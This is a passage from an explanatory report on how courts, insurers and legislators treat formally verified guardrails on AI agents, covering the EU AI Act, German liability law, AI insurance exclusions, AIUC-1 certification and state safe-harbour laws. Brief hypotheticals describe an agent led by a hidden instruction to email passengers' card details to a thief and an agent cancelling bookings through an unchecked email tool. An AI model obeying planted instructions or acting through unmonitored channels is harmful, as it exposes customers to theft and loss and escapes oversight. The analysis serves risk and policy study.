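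The Omnibus mentions guardrails in one place. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system isn't meant for this but could foreseeably and repeatedly do it, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible measures. It considers measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also consider how people might get around the safeguards, and must correct misuse that it observes or others report.

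This test covers only those banned uses, but it is the closest the Act comes to a reasonable-care standard for guardrails. A proof would have to be about the harmful images themselves. Proving that a filter blocks every prompt on a list would not help a provider much if users could get the same images by rephrasing their requests.

A future standard could make verified guardrails more valuable. For instance, if it required high-risk agents to log every consequential action before carrying it out, a company could use a proof to show that its software always does so. The software would be presumed to comply with the Act because it meets the standard, and the proof would be evidence that it does.

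For now, a company generally has to argue directly that its system meets the Act's requirements. Independent experts usually won't check that argument before launch, because the Act lets providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Only biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, may need an independent assessment. The bank could put its loan agent on the market before anyone outside the bank has looked at the formal specification.

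### Who enforces the Act, and what are the fines?

National authorities will supervise most deployers, and financial supervisors will generally handle a bank's credit agent. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a model company's own agent. If the AI Office investigates a company, it can accept the company's commitments and make them legally binding. For example, a company might offer to install a guardrail and could then be fined for switching it off.

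The Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk or transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure normally applies, but smaller companies face the lower one. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaching the high-risk or transparency duties. If it told its supervisor that it had "proved" its loan decisions fair, when the proof covered only tool calls, it would risk a fine of up to €20 million on top of any penalty for the decisions.

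A company's care can affect the size of a fine, because authorities have to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A well-maintained guardrail could therefore reduce a fine even if it doesn't show that the company complied. Authorities can already enforce the transparency duties, but they can't fine anyone for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027.

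### Can a victim claim compensation under the Act?

Fines don't go to the people an agent harms. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority, and it will entitle people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role, but it contains no general right to damages. By contrast, the EU's data protection law expressly gives people a claim for compensation and puts the burden on the company to prove it was not responsible for the harm.

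The Commission had planned to connect the AI Act to compensation through an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, a court would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. For providers of high-risk systems, this presumption would have applied only to breaches of particular AI Act duties, including human oversight.

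For high-risk systems, that presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself. A complete log and a specification that an expert could replay might have met that condition. The bank would then have avoided the presumption, but its records would have given the claimant the means to prove her case.

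In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive covers some of the same claims, but not those for purely financial losses. A rejected loan applicant therefore depends largely on data protection law and on national courts, which must decide for themselves what a breach of the AI Act means in a claim for damages.

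### How might German courts use the Act?

Section 823 of the German Civil Code provides two main grounds for compensation. Under its first paragraph, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health, property or a similar right must pay for the damage. This rule generally does not cover purely financial loss. The second paragraph makes a person liable for culpably breaching a "protective statute", meaning a law intended to protect individuals and not only the public. A claim under this paragraph can cover purely financial loss if the statute is meant to prevent such loss.

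Suppose that in 2028 the bank's agent confuses two applicants with the same name and declines the wrong one. She borrows elsewhere and pays €1,200 more in interest. The bank had never appointed the trained overseer that Article 26 requires. Under the second paragraph, she would have to prove that Article 26 protects people like her from this kind of loss, and that a competent overseer would probably have noticed the mistake.

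Two decisions of the EU's Court of Justice support different answers to whether the AI Act protects individuals in this way. In 2017 the court ruled on a German woman's claim against TÜV Rheinland, which had assessed the quality system of the company that made her defective breast implants. It held that such assessments are meant to protect patients, but that EU law doesn't automatically make the assessor liable to them and leaves that question to national law. In 2023, in a case about Mercedes-Benz diesel cars, the court held that EU rules on vehicle approval do protect individual buyers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers of cars with illegal emissions software to claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even though their loss was only financial.

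The applicant would rely on the diesel cases. Article 1 of the AI Act lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims, and the Act gives affected individuals some rights. The bank would answer that the Act regulates products and leaves enforcement to public authorities. It could add that the legislators considered a separate law on compensation but never adopted it.

The applicant's argument is probably stronger when the harm is a kind the Act names, such as injury or unlawful discrimination. Extra interest charged after a mix-up is further from those harms, so she could lose on this point even if a court accepted that Article 26 protects individuals. No German court could have settled this yet, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

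A verified guardrail would matter mainly after she had proved a breach. German courts often infer from the breach of a protective statute that the defendant was at fault, and expect the defendant to show otherwise. The guardrail's verification would not help the bank explain why it had appointed no overseer. It would help more if the breach were a gap in the log caused by a hidden bug, because the bank could then show that it had chosen a verified component, tested the connecting software and looked for gaps every week.

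The bank could comply with the Act and still lose the case. German courts generally treat public safety rules as a minimum, much as the Canadian court did in *Ryan*, and a presumption that a system conforms to the Act doesn't settle whether the bank was negligent.

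## How do insurers treat verified guardrails?

No insurer appears to offer better terms for a verified guardrail than for an ordinary rule-checker. Insurers that cover AI agents want safeguards but judge them mainly through testing and audits.

A guardrail can affect four of an insurer's decisions. Suppose an airline wants liability insurance for its refund agent. The insurer first decides whether to offer cover, and might refuse if the agent can pay refunds of any size. If it offers cover, it sets the price, called the premium. It may also attach conditions, such as keeping the guardrail switched on and reporting any new tool. After an accident, it decides whether to pay, which can depend on whether the airline met those conditions and described the guardrail truthfully.

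The airline can generally collect on its liability insurance without showing that it took reasonable care, because such insurance exists largely to cover carelessness. Evidence of care still matters to the insurer, which often pays for the airline's lawyers as well as any damages. The guardrail's specification and log could help the insurer win a case, or settle a weak one early.

### Ordinary insurance and the new exclusions

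Many companies already have some insurance for their agents without having asked for it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that general liability, professional and cyber insurance absorbed losses involving AI because the policies didn't exclude them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents and arranges insurance for them, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

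In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published three optional endorsements, or amendments, that let insurers explicitly exclude some generative AI risks from general liability insurance. This ISO is part of the data company Verisk and is unrelated to the international standards body. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists the three forms. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. CG 35 08 applies to the separate cover for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

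The table shows what CG 40 47 would change for a hotel. An airline would be a more complicated example because airlines buy specialised insurance for injuries on board.

| What the hotel's agent does | Ordinary general liability insurance | With CG 40 47 added |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a nut allergy from a dinner booking, and the guest falls ill | Probably pays | Doesn't pay |
| Falsely tells customers that a rival hotel has bedbugs | Probably pays | Doesn't pay |
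| Cancels the wrong guest's room, and he pays more elsewhere | Doesn't pay, because he lost only money | No change |
| Deletes a client's electronic records | Usually doesn't pay, because standard wording doesn't treat data as property | No change |

The hotel needs another kind of insurance anyway for losses like the third. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services, may pay for some wrong chatbot answers, according to a researcher quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

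A verified guardrail wouldn't stop the exclusion from applying to the hotel. Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The agent meets that definition, even though LeanGuard, which checks the agent's calls, is ordinary software and does not. If the agent deletes the allergy record and the guardrail allows the call, a court would probably still find that the illness arose out of generative AI.

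Insurers' interest in these forms is growing, but nobody seems to have published how many policies contain them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer, told Jergler in August that she had seen insurers file more requests with state regulators to use the forms, which she took as a sign that they would soon adopt them. A month later, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers were still silent and no clear standard had emerged.

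Broad exclusions may also lead to disputes over what caused a loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Nick Studer of the insurance broker Marsh as saying that AI will often be "impossible to unbundle" from a loss's other causes. For example, a hotel employee might attach an allergy note to the wrong guest, and the agent might then send the kitchen an order without the note. The hotel would blame the employee, and the insurer would blame the agent. The guardrail's log could show which record the agent used, but the court would still have to decide what "arising out of" means.

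### Insurance written for AI

Specialist insurance expressly covers AI failures. In May 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, began backing a product from Armilla, a Canadian company. March (2025), in *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond*, reports that the product covers damages and legal fees when an AI tool harms customers or others, and that earlier technology insurance usually had low limits. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* lists coverage for financial losses from inaccurate answers and for agents' incorrect decisions and failures to escalate. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million and also lists improper tool use as a covered failure.

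This insurance covers false advice as well as bad tool calls, so an insurer has to estimate risks that a guardrail's proof doesn't address. AIUC has published the most detailed account of how it estimates them.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The July 2026 version accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The standard lists controls under each requirement that a company should have and others it may add.

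| Requirement | What the standard expects | What LeanGuard could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| D003: restrict unsafe tool calls | Validation and authorisation of calls, limits on rates and transactions, and logging; human approval is optional | Exact rules, limits and a log |
| B006: prevent unauthorised actions | Technical limits on the systems an agent can reach, with alerts; checking each call against a defined policy before it runs is optional | The optional check |
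| D004: third-party testing of tool calls | Outside experts try to trigger unauthorised actions at least every three months | Fewer successful attacks, but no exemption from testing |
| D001 and D002: false statements | Safeguards for factual accuracy, and outside testing at least every three months | Nothing |
| E015: log the system's activity | Records of inputs, processing and outputs; protection against tampering is optional | Part of the record |

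No requirement or optional control calls for a formal proof. LeanGuard would be good evidence under D003, but an airline with a competent unverified checker could satisfy the same requirement. Checking each call against a policy before it runs is the feature closest to a verified guardrail, and even that is optional. By contrast, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* marks outside testing as mandatory and calls for a report with findings and deadlines for fixing them.

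AIUC's submission gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would supply its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls. An assessor would then try to make the agent exceed its authority, and the report would record the findings, the fixes, the retest and the remaining risk. AIUC recommends reviewing the relevant controls again after a material change, such as a new model, tool or guardrail. It also prefers records of what the agent did to the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached a decision. The preferred records include "policy-gate outcomes", which LeanGuard's log contains.

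Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company fix them and runs the technical tests. An accredited firm, such as Sigman's employer, Schellman, then carries out an audit. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors review the live system's code, settings and logs.

ElevenLabs (2026), which makes voice agents, was the first company to use insurance based on AIUC-1. It announced its cover on 11 February and reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It describes its safeguards as simulated attacks, instructions in the prompt, live moderation and monitoring of calls, but doesn't mention a formal proof. The insurance can cover cases where an agent gives a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs didn't announce the premium, the limit or the number of tests its agents failed.

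An agent that passed all 5,835 tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.05%, or about 51 failures in the airline's 100,000 conversations a year. If each test is independent and an agent fails with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations, whereas AIUC's are deliberately hostile. A proof can completely rule out a forbidden tool call if its conditions hold, but only testing also covers the conversation, so an insurer would reasonably want both.

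### One company with four roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser objects to how AIUC has organised this work. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, and the company seeking certification chooses which one to hire and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which system to submit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

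AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so it has a reason to be strict. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC bears the losses. But in ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, referred to "leading insurers" offering the cover, which suggests that other companies bear at least some of the losses. If AIUC earned a 15% commission ($7,500) on a $50,000 premium and a partner insurer paid a $1 million claim, AIUC might lose the partner's future business, but not the $1 million.

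The partner insurer could stop accepting the certificates after a few costly claims. That is a real check, but investors before 2008 also had their own money at stake and still relied on inflated credit ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. On that reasoning, one company can sensibly both test and insure an agent. Zeltser's objection is much stronger if the tester earns a fee from every certificate and bears little of each loss.

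AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assessments. It also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods could lead to "correlated false confidence". A buyer who takes that warning seriously would ask AIUC for the test results and its share of each loss.

### Harbor blocks calls and insures the rest

Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a San Francisco startup that combines insurance with checks on AI agents while they run. Harbor lists every agent a company runs and measures the risk of each. It then checks the agents' decisions against the company's own rules, blocks those that break them, and insures the remaining risk. It measures the risk again whenever an agent's model, tools or data change.

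Of the insurance products on offer, this comes closest to being built around a guardrail, though Harbor doesn't claim to have a formal proof. The insurance could help with errors in the rules themselves, which a proof that the rules are enforced wouldn't catch. If the airline's rules mistakenly give gold members three free bags instead of four, Harbor's checker would enforce the mistake. But if the insurance covers the resulting claims, Harbor has a financial reason to compare the rules with the baggage table before it starts.

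How far this works depends on the policy's wording. If an employee gives an agent an email tool and Harbor's inventory misses it, the airline would want to know whether Harbor still pays for harm done by email. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to cover the remaining risk with its own money. It has $10 million in initial funding, so it would presumably need backing from larger insurers for any large claim. Harbor launched only in October 2026, so nobody can yet judge it by its losses.

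### Does a proof lower the premium?

No public evidence shows that any insurer has lowered a premium because a company used formal enforcement. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* only predicted such discounts. Sharon Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Kvist made a similar prediction about certification in July 2025. He expected that agents that passed an AIUC-1 audit could get better terms, just as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags. His prediction applied to audited agents, whether or not they had a proof.

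The airline from the earlier worked example helps explain why a discount for the proof might be small. Suppose every harmed customer claims and the insurance covers everything from the first dollar. Suppose also that the insurer expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, so it sets the price by dividing expected claims by 0.6.

| What the airline has | Expected claims from tool calls | Expected claims from false advice | Premium |
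|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | $300,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Ordinary rule-checker | $15,000 | $150,000 | $275,000 |
| Verified guardrail | $0 | $150,000 | $250,000 |

The ordinary checker saves the airline $475,000 in premiums. The proof saves another $25,000, which is less than the $40,000 it cost in the earlier example. The insurer has more to gain from asking about false advice than about the proof.

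Real insurance is less generous because the insured company normally pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible. With a deductible of $25,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing towards a $150 mistake. It would care mainly about rare, expensive accidents, including a small mistake that an agent repeats until it becomes one large claim.

A proof might be more useful there, because it can cap the loss. Suppose the specification forbids more than 50 cancellations a day without an employee's approval. If the agent starts cancelling the wrong bookings and nobody notices for four days, it can harm at most 200 passengers, for a total loss of $30,000 at $150 each. An insurer can calculate that cap without knowing how often agents go wrong. AIUC-1 already requires rate limits but doesn't require a proof of them, so a proof adds only the assurance that the limit has no hidden exception.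 Even so, this is probably the best argument a company could make for a discount today, because insurers know so little about how often agents go wrong.

### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and agents have produced few. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in October that claim activity had been very limited so far, as Saini reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, adds that traditional statistical models will struggle to keep pace with the technology. By the time an insurer had collected three years of claims about one AI model, its customers would probably have stopped using it.

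GovAI also warns of correlated losses, because many companies depend on a few model developers. Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom cause losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It should expect 10 claims, or $10 million. If the risks are independent, it will see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the companies use the same model and the only danger is a faulty update that affects them all, the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer would need far more capital to cover that $1 billion loss.

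A verified guardrail could weaken that link, since a faulty model update can't change the rules or make the guardrail allow a forbidden call. But a shared guardrail could also create a new link. If all 1,000 companies used the same one and its adapter misread fares after a software update, they could all make the same mistake on the same day. An insurer would therefore want to know which guardrail and model each customer uses.

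The report proposes eight kinds of infrastructure for insurers, including shared incident data, catastrophe models, standards and monitoring. It argues that if the whole industry coordinates, insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, at least 40 times Armilla's current limit. The guardrails' logs could supply some of the data, because they record blocked attempts as well as accidents. An insurer could learn from 40 blocked cancellations without waiting for passengers to lose their seats. It would need to interpret the counts carefully, though, because agents in LeanGuard's tests often repeated the same blocked call.

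### When a company overstates its safeguards

A company can lose its insurance if it describes a safeguard inaccurately. In April 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, issued cyber insurance to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, for remote and administrative access. The following month, it suffered a ransomware attack.

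In *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022), the insurer alleged that the manufacturer had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not for its server. Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or treat it as though it had never existed. Both sides agreed to rescission in August, so the court never ruled on whether the manufacturer's statement about its authentication was false or how much the missing control had mattered.

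The alleged gap is very similar to an unwatched channel. Suppose an insurance application includes the question, "Does software check all of your agent's actions before they take effect?" The airline answers yes because LeanGuard checks every booking and refund, but the agent also has an email tool that LeanGuard doesn't control. The email tool makes the answer wrong, although the theorem is still correct. Attaching the statement of scope described earlier would be much safer than answering with one word.

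Honest mistakes can matter too. Under Illinois law, an insurer may rescind over a false statement that materially affected the risk it accepted, even if the company didn't intend to deceive. English law is more lenient with businesses that make an honest mistake. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, it may reduce the payment in proportion:

payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

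If the airline paid £80,000 and the correct premium was £100,000, the insurer would pay £400,000 of a £500,000 claim. If the insurer would not have insured the airline on any terms, it can refuse the whole claim but must return the premium.

A guardrail's narrow scope can help the airline. Suppose its English insurance policy requires it to keep the guardrail running, an engineer switches it off for a week, and the agent gives a passenger false advice that week. The 2015 Act generally stops an insurer from relying on such a breach if it could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A guardrail on tool calls would not have checked the advice, so the insurer would probably have to pay. If the agent had instead cancelled the wrong booking, the log would show that the guardrail was off, and the insurer could probably refuse to pay.

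### Could insurers' demands become the legal standard of care?

Insurers can influence the standard of care by changing what companies normally do. If most insurers required quarterly testing of tool calls, most companies with insured agents would arrange it, and a court could treat that custom as evidence of reasonable care. GovAI points to two earlier examples. Underwriters Laboratories grew out of insurers' concern about electrical fires and began testing appliances. In the Closed Claims Project, begun in the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on finished malpractice claims to learn what had harmed patients. The results supported routine monitoring of patients' oxygen levels, and an anaesthetist who omitted it today would find that very hard to defend.

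AIUC-1 doesn't have that kind of influence yet, but lawyers could already cite it. A claimant could use it against a company that never had outsiders test its agent's tool calls. A defendant without a verified guardrail could point out that even a standard written for insurance treats checks against a policy as optional. Claimants in American federal courts would do better to cite the standard than the insurance policy, because the rules of evidence don't let them use a company's insurance coverage to prove it was careless. A certificate wouldn't settle the question of liability for the company either. AIUC itself tells the Financial Stability Board that certification doesn't guarantee safety or transfer accountability.

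Judges also have a reason to be cautious about adopting insurers' demands, because insurers and courts count different losses. If a policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $25 million limit, the insurer gains nothing from preventing a $150 mistake or from reducing a $60 million loss to $40 million, although both count under the Learned Hand test. Insurers could therefore be satisfied with an airline that has excellent protection against runaway agents but does little to prevent false refund advice, even if cheap staff-written answers would stop much of it.

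## Should the law give verified guardrails a presumption or a safe harbour?

A legislature could decide in advance how much a verified guardrail should help a company in court. None appears to have done so, but several American states have protected companies that follow recognised standards for cybersecurity or AI, or have considered it. Giving guardrails similar legal credit, meaning a presumption or a defence, makes sense if four things are true:

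- Enforcement lowers the risk of harm.
- A court can check a proof more easily than a model's behaviour.
- Credit would lead more companies to install guardrails.
- The guarantee covers the harm in dispute.

### Does enforcement lower the risk?

LeanGuard's tests suggest that it does, at least for forbidden tool calls. But a company that wants legal credit could write rules so narrow that its guardrail almost never blocks anything. An airline could forbid refunds above $1 million, prove as soundly as LeanGuard does that its software enforces this rule, and rely on the prompt for everything else.

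Supporters can reply that a narrow specification should give only narrow protection, limited to harms that a listed rule addresses. The million-dollar rule then would not protect the airline when its agent cancels the wrong man's ticket. This is a good answer, but accepting it means giving up a general safe harbour.

Another difficulty is that an ordinary rule-checker may provide most of the benefit without a proof. In the worked example, adding the proof cost more than the losses it prevented. A law that rewarded only proofs would push companies to spend money on the less useful part. Until proofs become cheaper, a legislature would have better reason to reward enforcement in general and let companies use a proof to show that their checker works.

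Rules also go out of date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of a bill to certify AI systems, that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks, and that the likely result was a "check-the-box" approach to safety. A guardrail's proof is less likely to go out of date than a model's certificate, because the proof assumes nothing about the model. The specification and the list of tools do go out of date, so any credit would have to end when they no longer match what the airline does.

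### Is a proof easier for a court to check?

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the California bill, argues that negligence law is a poor fit for AI because courts set the standard of care only after somebody has been hurt, judges and jurors aren't experts, and the technology may have changed by the time of the trial. It wants experts to keep the standards current and companies to have a clear, affordable way to meet them, while claimants can still go to court.

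A verified guardrail seems well suited to this approach, since an expert witness can read its rules and replay the disputed call.

According to the committee's analysis, the Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts can already do what the bill's supporters want. A company can argue that it met its duty by following a good standard, and a claimant can argue that the standard was inadequate. On this view, courts have reason to admit an easily checked proof as evidence and trust it on the point it covers, but being easy to check doesn't make that point more important to the case. A lorry's speed recorder can reliably show that the driver kept to the limit, but the court still has to ask whether he was watching the road.

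Supporters can argue that a presumption of reasonable care for verified guardrails would make the law more predictable. An airline deciding today whether to install a guardrail can't know how a judge will weigh it in three years, and a presumption would remove that uncertainty. How much this helps depends on how much of a typical dispute the presumption would settle.

### Would credit lead more companies to install guardrails?

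In the worked example, if only a third of the harmed customers claim, the guardrail leaves the airline $38,000 a year worse off. Any legal credit that saved it more than that in claims and lawyers' fees would change its decision, and its customers would avoid $300,000 in losses. This incentive is probably the best argument for credit.

Too much credit would discourage other precautions, though. If the guardrail gave the airline a full defence for everything its agent does, the airline would owe nothing for false advice and could save $10,000 by dropping its staff-written answers to common refund questions. Limiting the credit to tool calls would avoid this problem, but the credit would then be worth less to the airline, possibly less than $38,000.

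The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised a related concern about the original bill, which protected companies against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. That protection gives a company a reason not to look for dangers in its system, because what it learns could help show intent.

Credit could also favour large firms. Suppose a company must pay $20,000 a year for an independent review of its rules. That adds 20 cents to each of the airline's 100,000 conversations, but $10 to each conversation at a travel agency that handles 2,000. Reviewers may be scarce too. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could have qualified as certifiers under the original bill.

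A legislature could scale its requirements to the size of the company, as Ohio does for cybersecurity, but losing a seat harms a passenger just as much when a small agency cancels it as when a large airline does. It may work better for companies to share the cost by having a trade association pay for one review of a standard set of refund rules, although any mistake the reviewer missed would then affect every member.

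### What have legislatures tried?

| Law or bill | What it gives the company | Can it affect a victim's own lawsuit? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's cybersecurity law (2018) | Full defence | Yes, for data breaches | In force |
| Federal RISE Act (2025) | Full defence for some developers | Yes | Bill in a Senate committee |
| Texas's AI law (2025) | Presumption, plus a defence for some violations | No | In force |
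| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Presumption | No | A law without the presumption replaces it in January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | Evidence | Yes | Signed; the state has until January 2028 to set up the scheme |

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* is the closest law to a working safe harbour. To qualify, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme's appropriate scale depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools.

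A business that meets these terms has an affirmative defence, which it must raise and prove itself. The defence defeats tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on inadequate security. An airline might be able to use it if a hidden instruction made its agent email passengers' names and card details to a thief. It wouldn't help with a cancelled ticket, because that isn't a data breach.

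The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would protect AI developers, and according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the protection covers errors that AI systems make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says that this is not blanket immunity and that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would still have to verify the system's outputs.

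Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that developers would have to publish details of their models' training data, performance and known limitations. They would lose the bill's protection from lawsuits if they acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill would not affect an airline whose own agent misinforms a passenger, because no licensed professional is involved. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

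The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* presumes that a person used the reasonable care its AI chapter requires, and the person doesn't have to do anything to qualify. This presumption does little because most of the chapter's prohibitions depend on intent, such as intent to discriminate unlawfully, so care will seldom be the issue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case for penalties, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation.

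The NIST-based defence in Texas is also narrow. It protects a company only if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, and discovers the violation through its own internal review. Discovering the violation through testing or outside feedback are separate ways to qualify for the same defence. A guardrail's log could help a company find a violation, but neither the presumption nor the defence would apply if a passenger sued for negligence.

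Colorado has dropped its presumption. Under its 2024 law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), a developer of a high-risk system who complied with the law's requirements would be presumed to have used reasonable care against discrimination, but only in cases brought by the attorney general. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed a replacement statute on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

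The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no such presumption and provides that complying with it is no defence to breaking another law. The new law would cover the bank's loan agent but generally not an agent that handles fares and refunds. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Without the presumption, those frameworks would be ordinary evidence.

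In under 18 months, California moved from treating certification as a full defence to treating it as a presumption, and then as evidence. The March 2025 version protected any defendant against claims for injury or property damage if a private certifier had approved the AI system, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable.

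The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption for developers. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators later removed the presumption too.

SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, makes an audit under a standard identified by the scheme "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. An audit of an airline's guardrail could therefore give the airline useful evidence, but the claimant could still challenge any part of it.

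The retreats in Colorado and California are only weak evidence against presumptions, because legislators also drop provisions for political reasons. Evidence of how such laws work in practice would be more useful, but no study appears to have been published on whether Ohio's eight-year-old law improved companies' security or reduced lawsuits. Court judgments wouldn't be enough to show this, since an effective defence might work mainly by discouraging people from suing or leading them to settle for less. Comparing Ohio businesses with those in neighbouring states would also be difficult, because the law protects businesses based elsewhere when they are sued in Ohio. The claim that credit changes companies' behaviour therefore rests on reasoning about incentives.

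### Does the guarantee cover the harm in dispute?

A verified guardrail's guarantee usually doesn't cover the harm that leads to a lawsuit. If it had, and the guardrail worked as proved, the guardrail would have blocked the tool call that caused the harm. A lawsuit over an agent with a working guardrail is therefore about something outside the guarantee, or about an action that the airline's rules deliberately allow.

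The table applies the four possible weights to the test cases described earlier, assuming that each passenger sues for negligence and that the airline owed a duty of care for the loss. The presumption and the full defence in the table protect any company with a verified guardrail, whatever the guardrail's rules cover.

| Case | No special weight | Evidence | Rebuttable presumption | Full defence |
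|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule: the agent charges $50 for a free bag | She probably wins, because the rule contradicts the airline's own baggage table | Same result | She wins once she produces the baggage table | She loses |
| Wrong record: an employee's misfiled booking leads to a cancellation | He probably wins if the misfiling was careless | Same result, though the log helps to locate the mistake | He wins only if he can trace the mistake in the airline's records | He loses |
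| Unwatched channel: the agent cancels a booking by email | He probably wins, because the airline added the tool without a check | Same result | He wins if he learns that the email tool bypassed the guardrail | He loses |
| Wrong words: the agent gives false refund advice | She wins if the airline can't show care over its advice, as in *Moffatt* | Same result | She must identify a precaution the airline should have taken | She loses |

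Treating the proof as evidence doesn't change the likely result in any of these cases, because none of the passengers claims that the software misapplied a rule. If the man with the misfiled booking did claim that the guardrail had skipped its ownership check, the proof and the log would be strong evidence that it hadn't. The court would then consider the employee's mistake.

The broad presumption matters most to passengers who can't examine the airline's internal processes. Moffatt won without identifying anything the airline had done wrong in building or testing its chatbot. Under the presumption, a passenger with the same complaint might lose, even though the proof about the guardrails is unrelated to the chatbot's advice.

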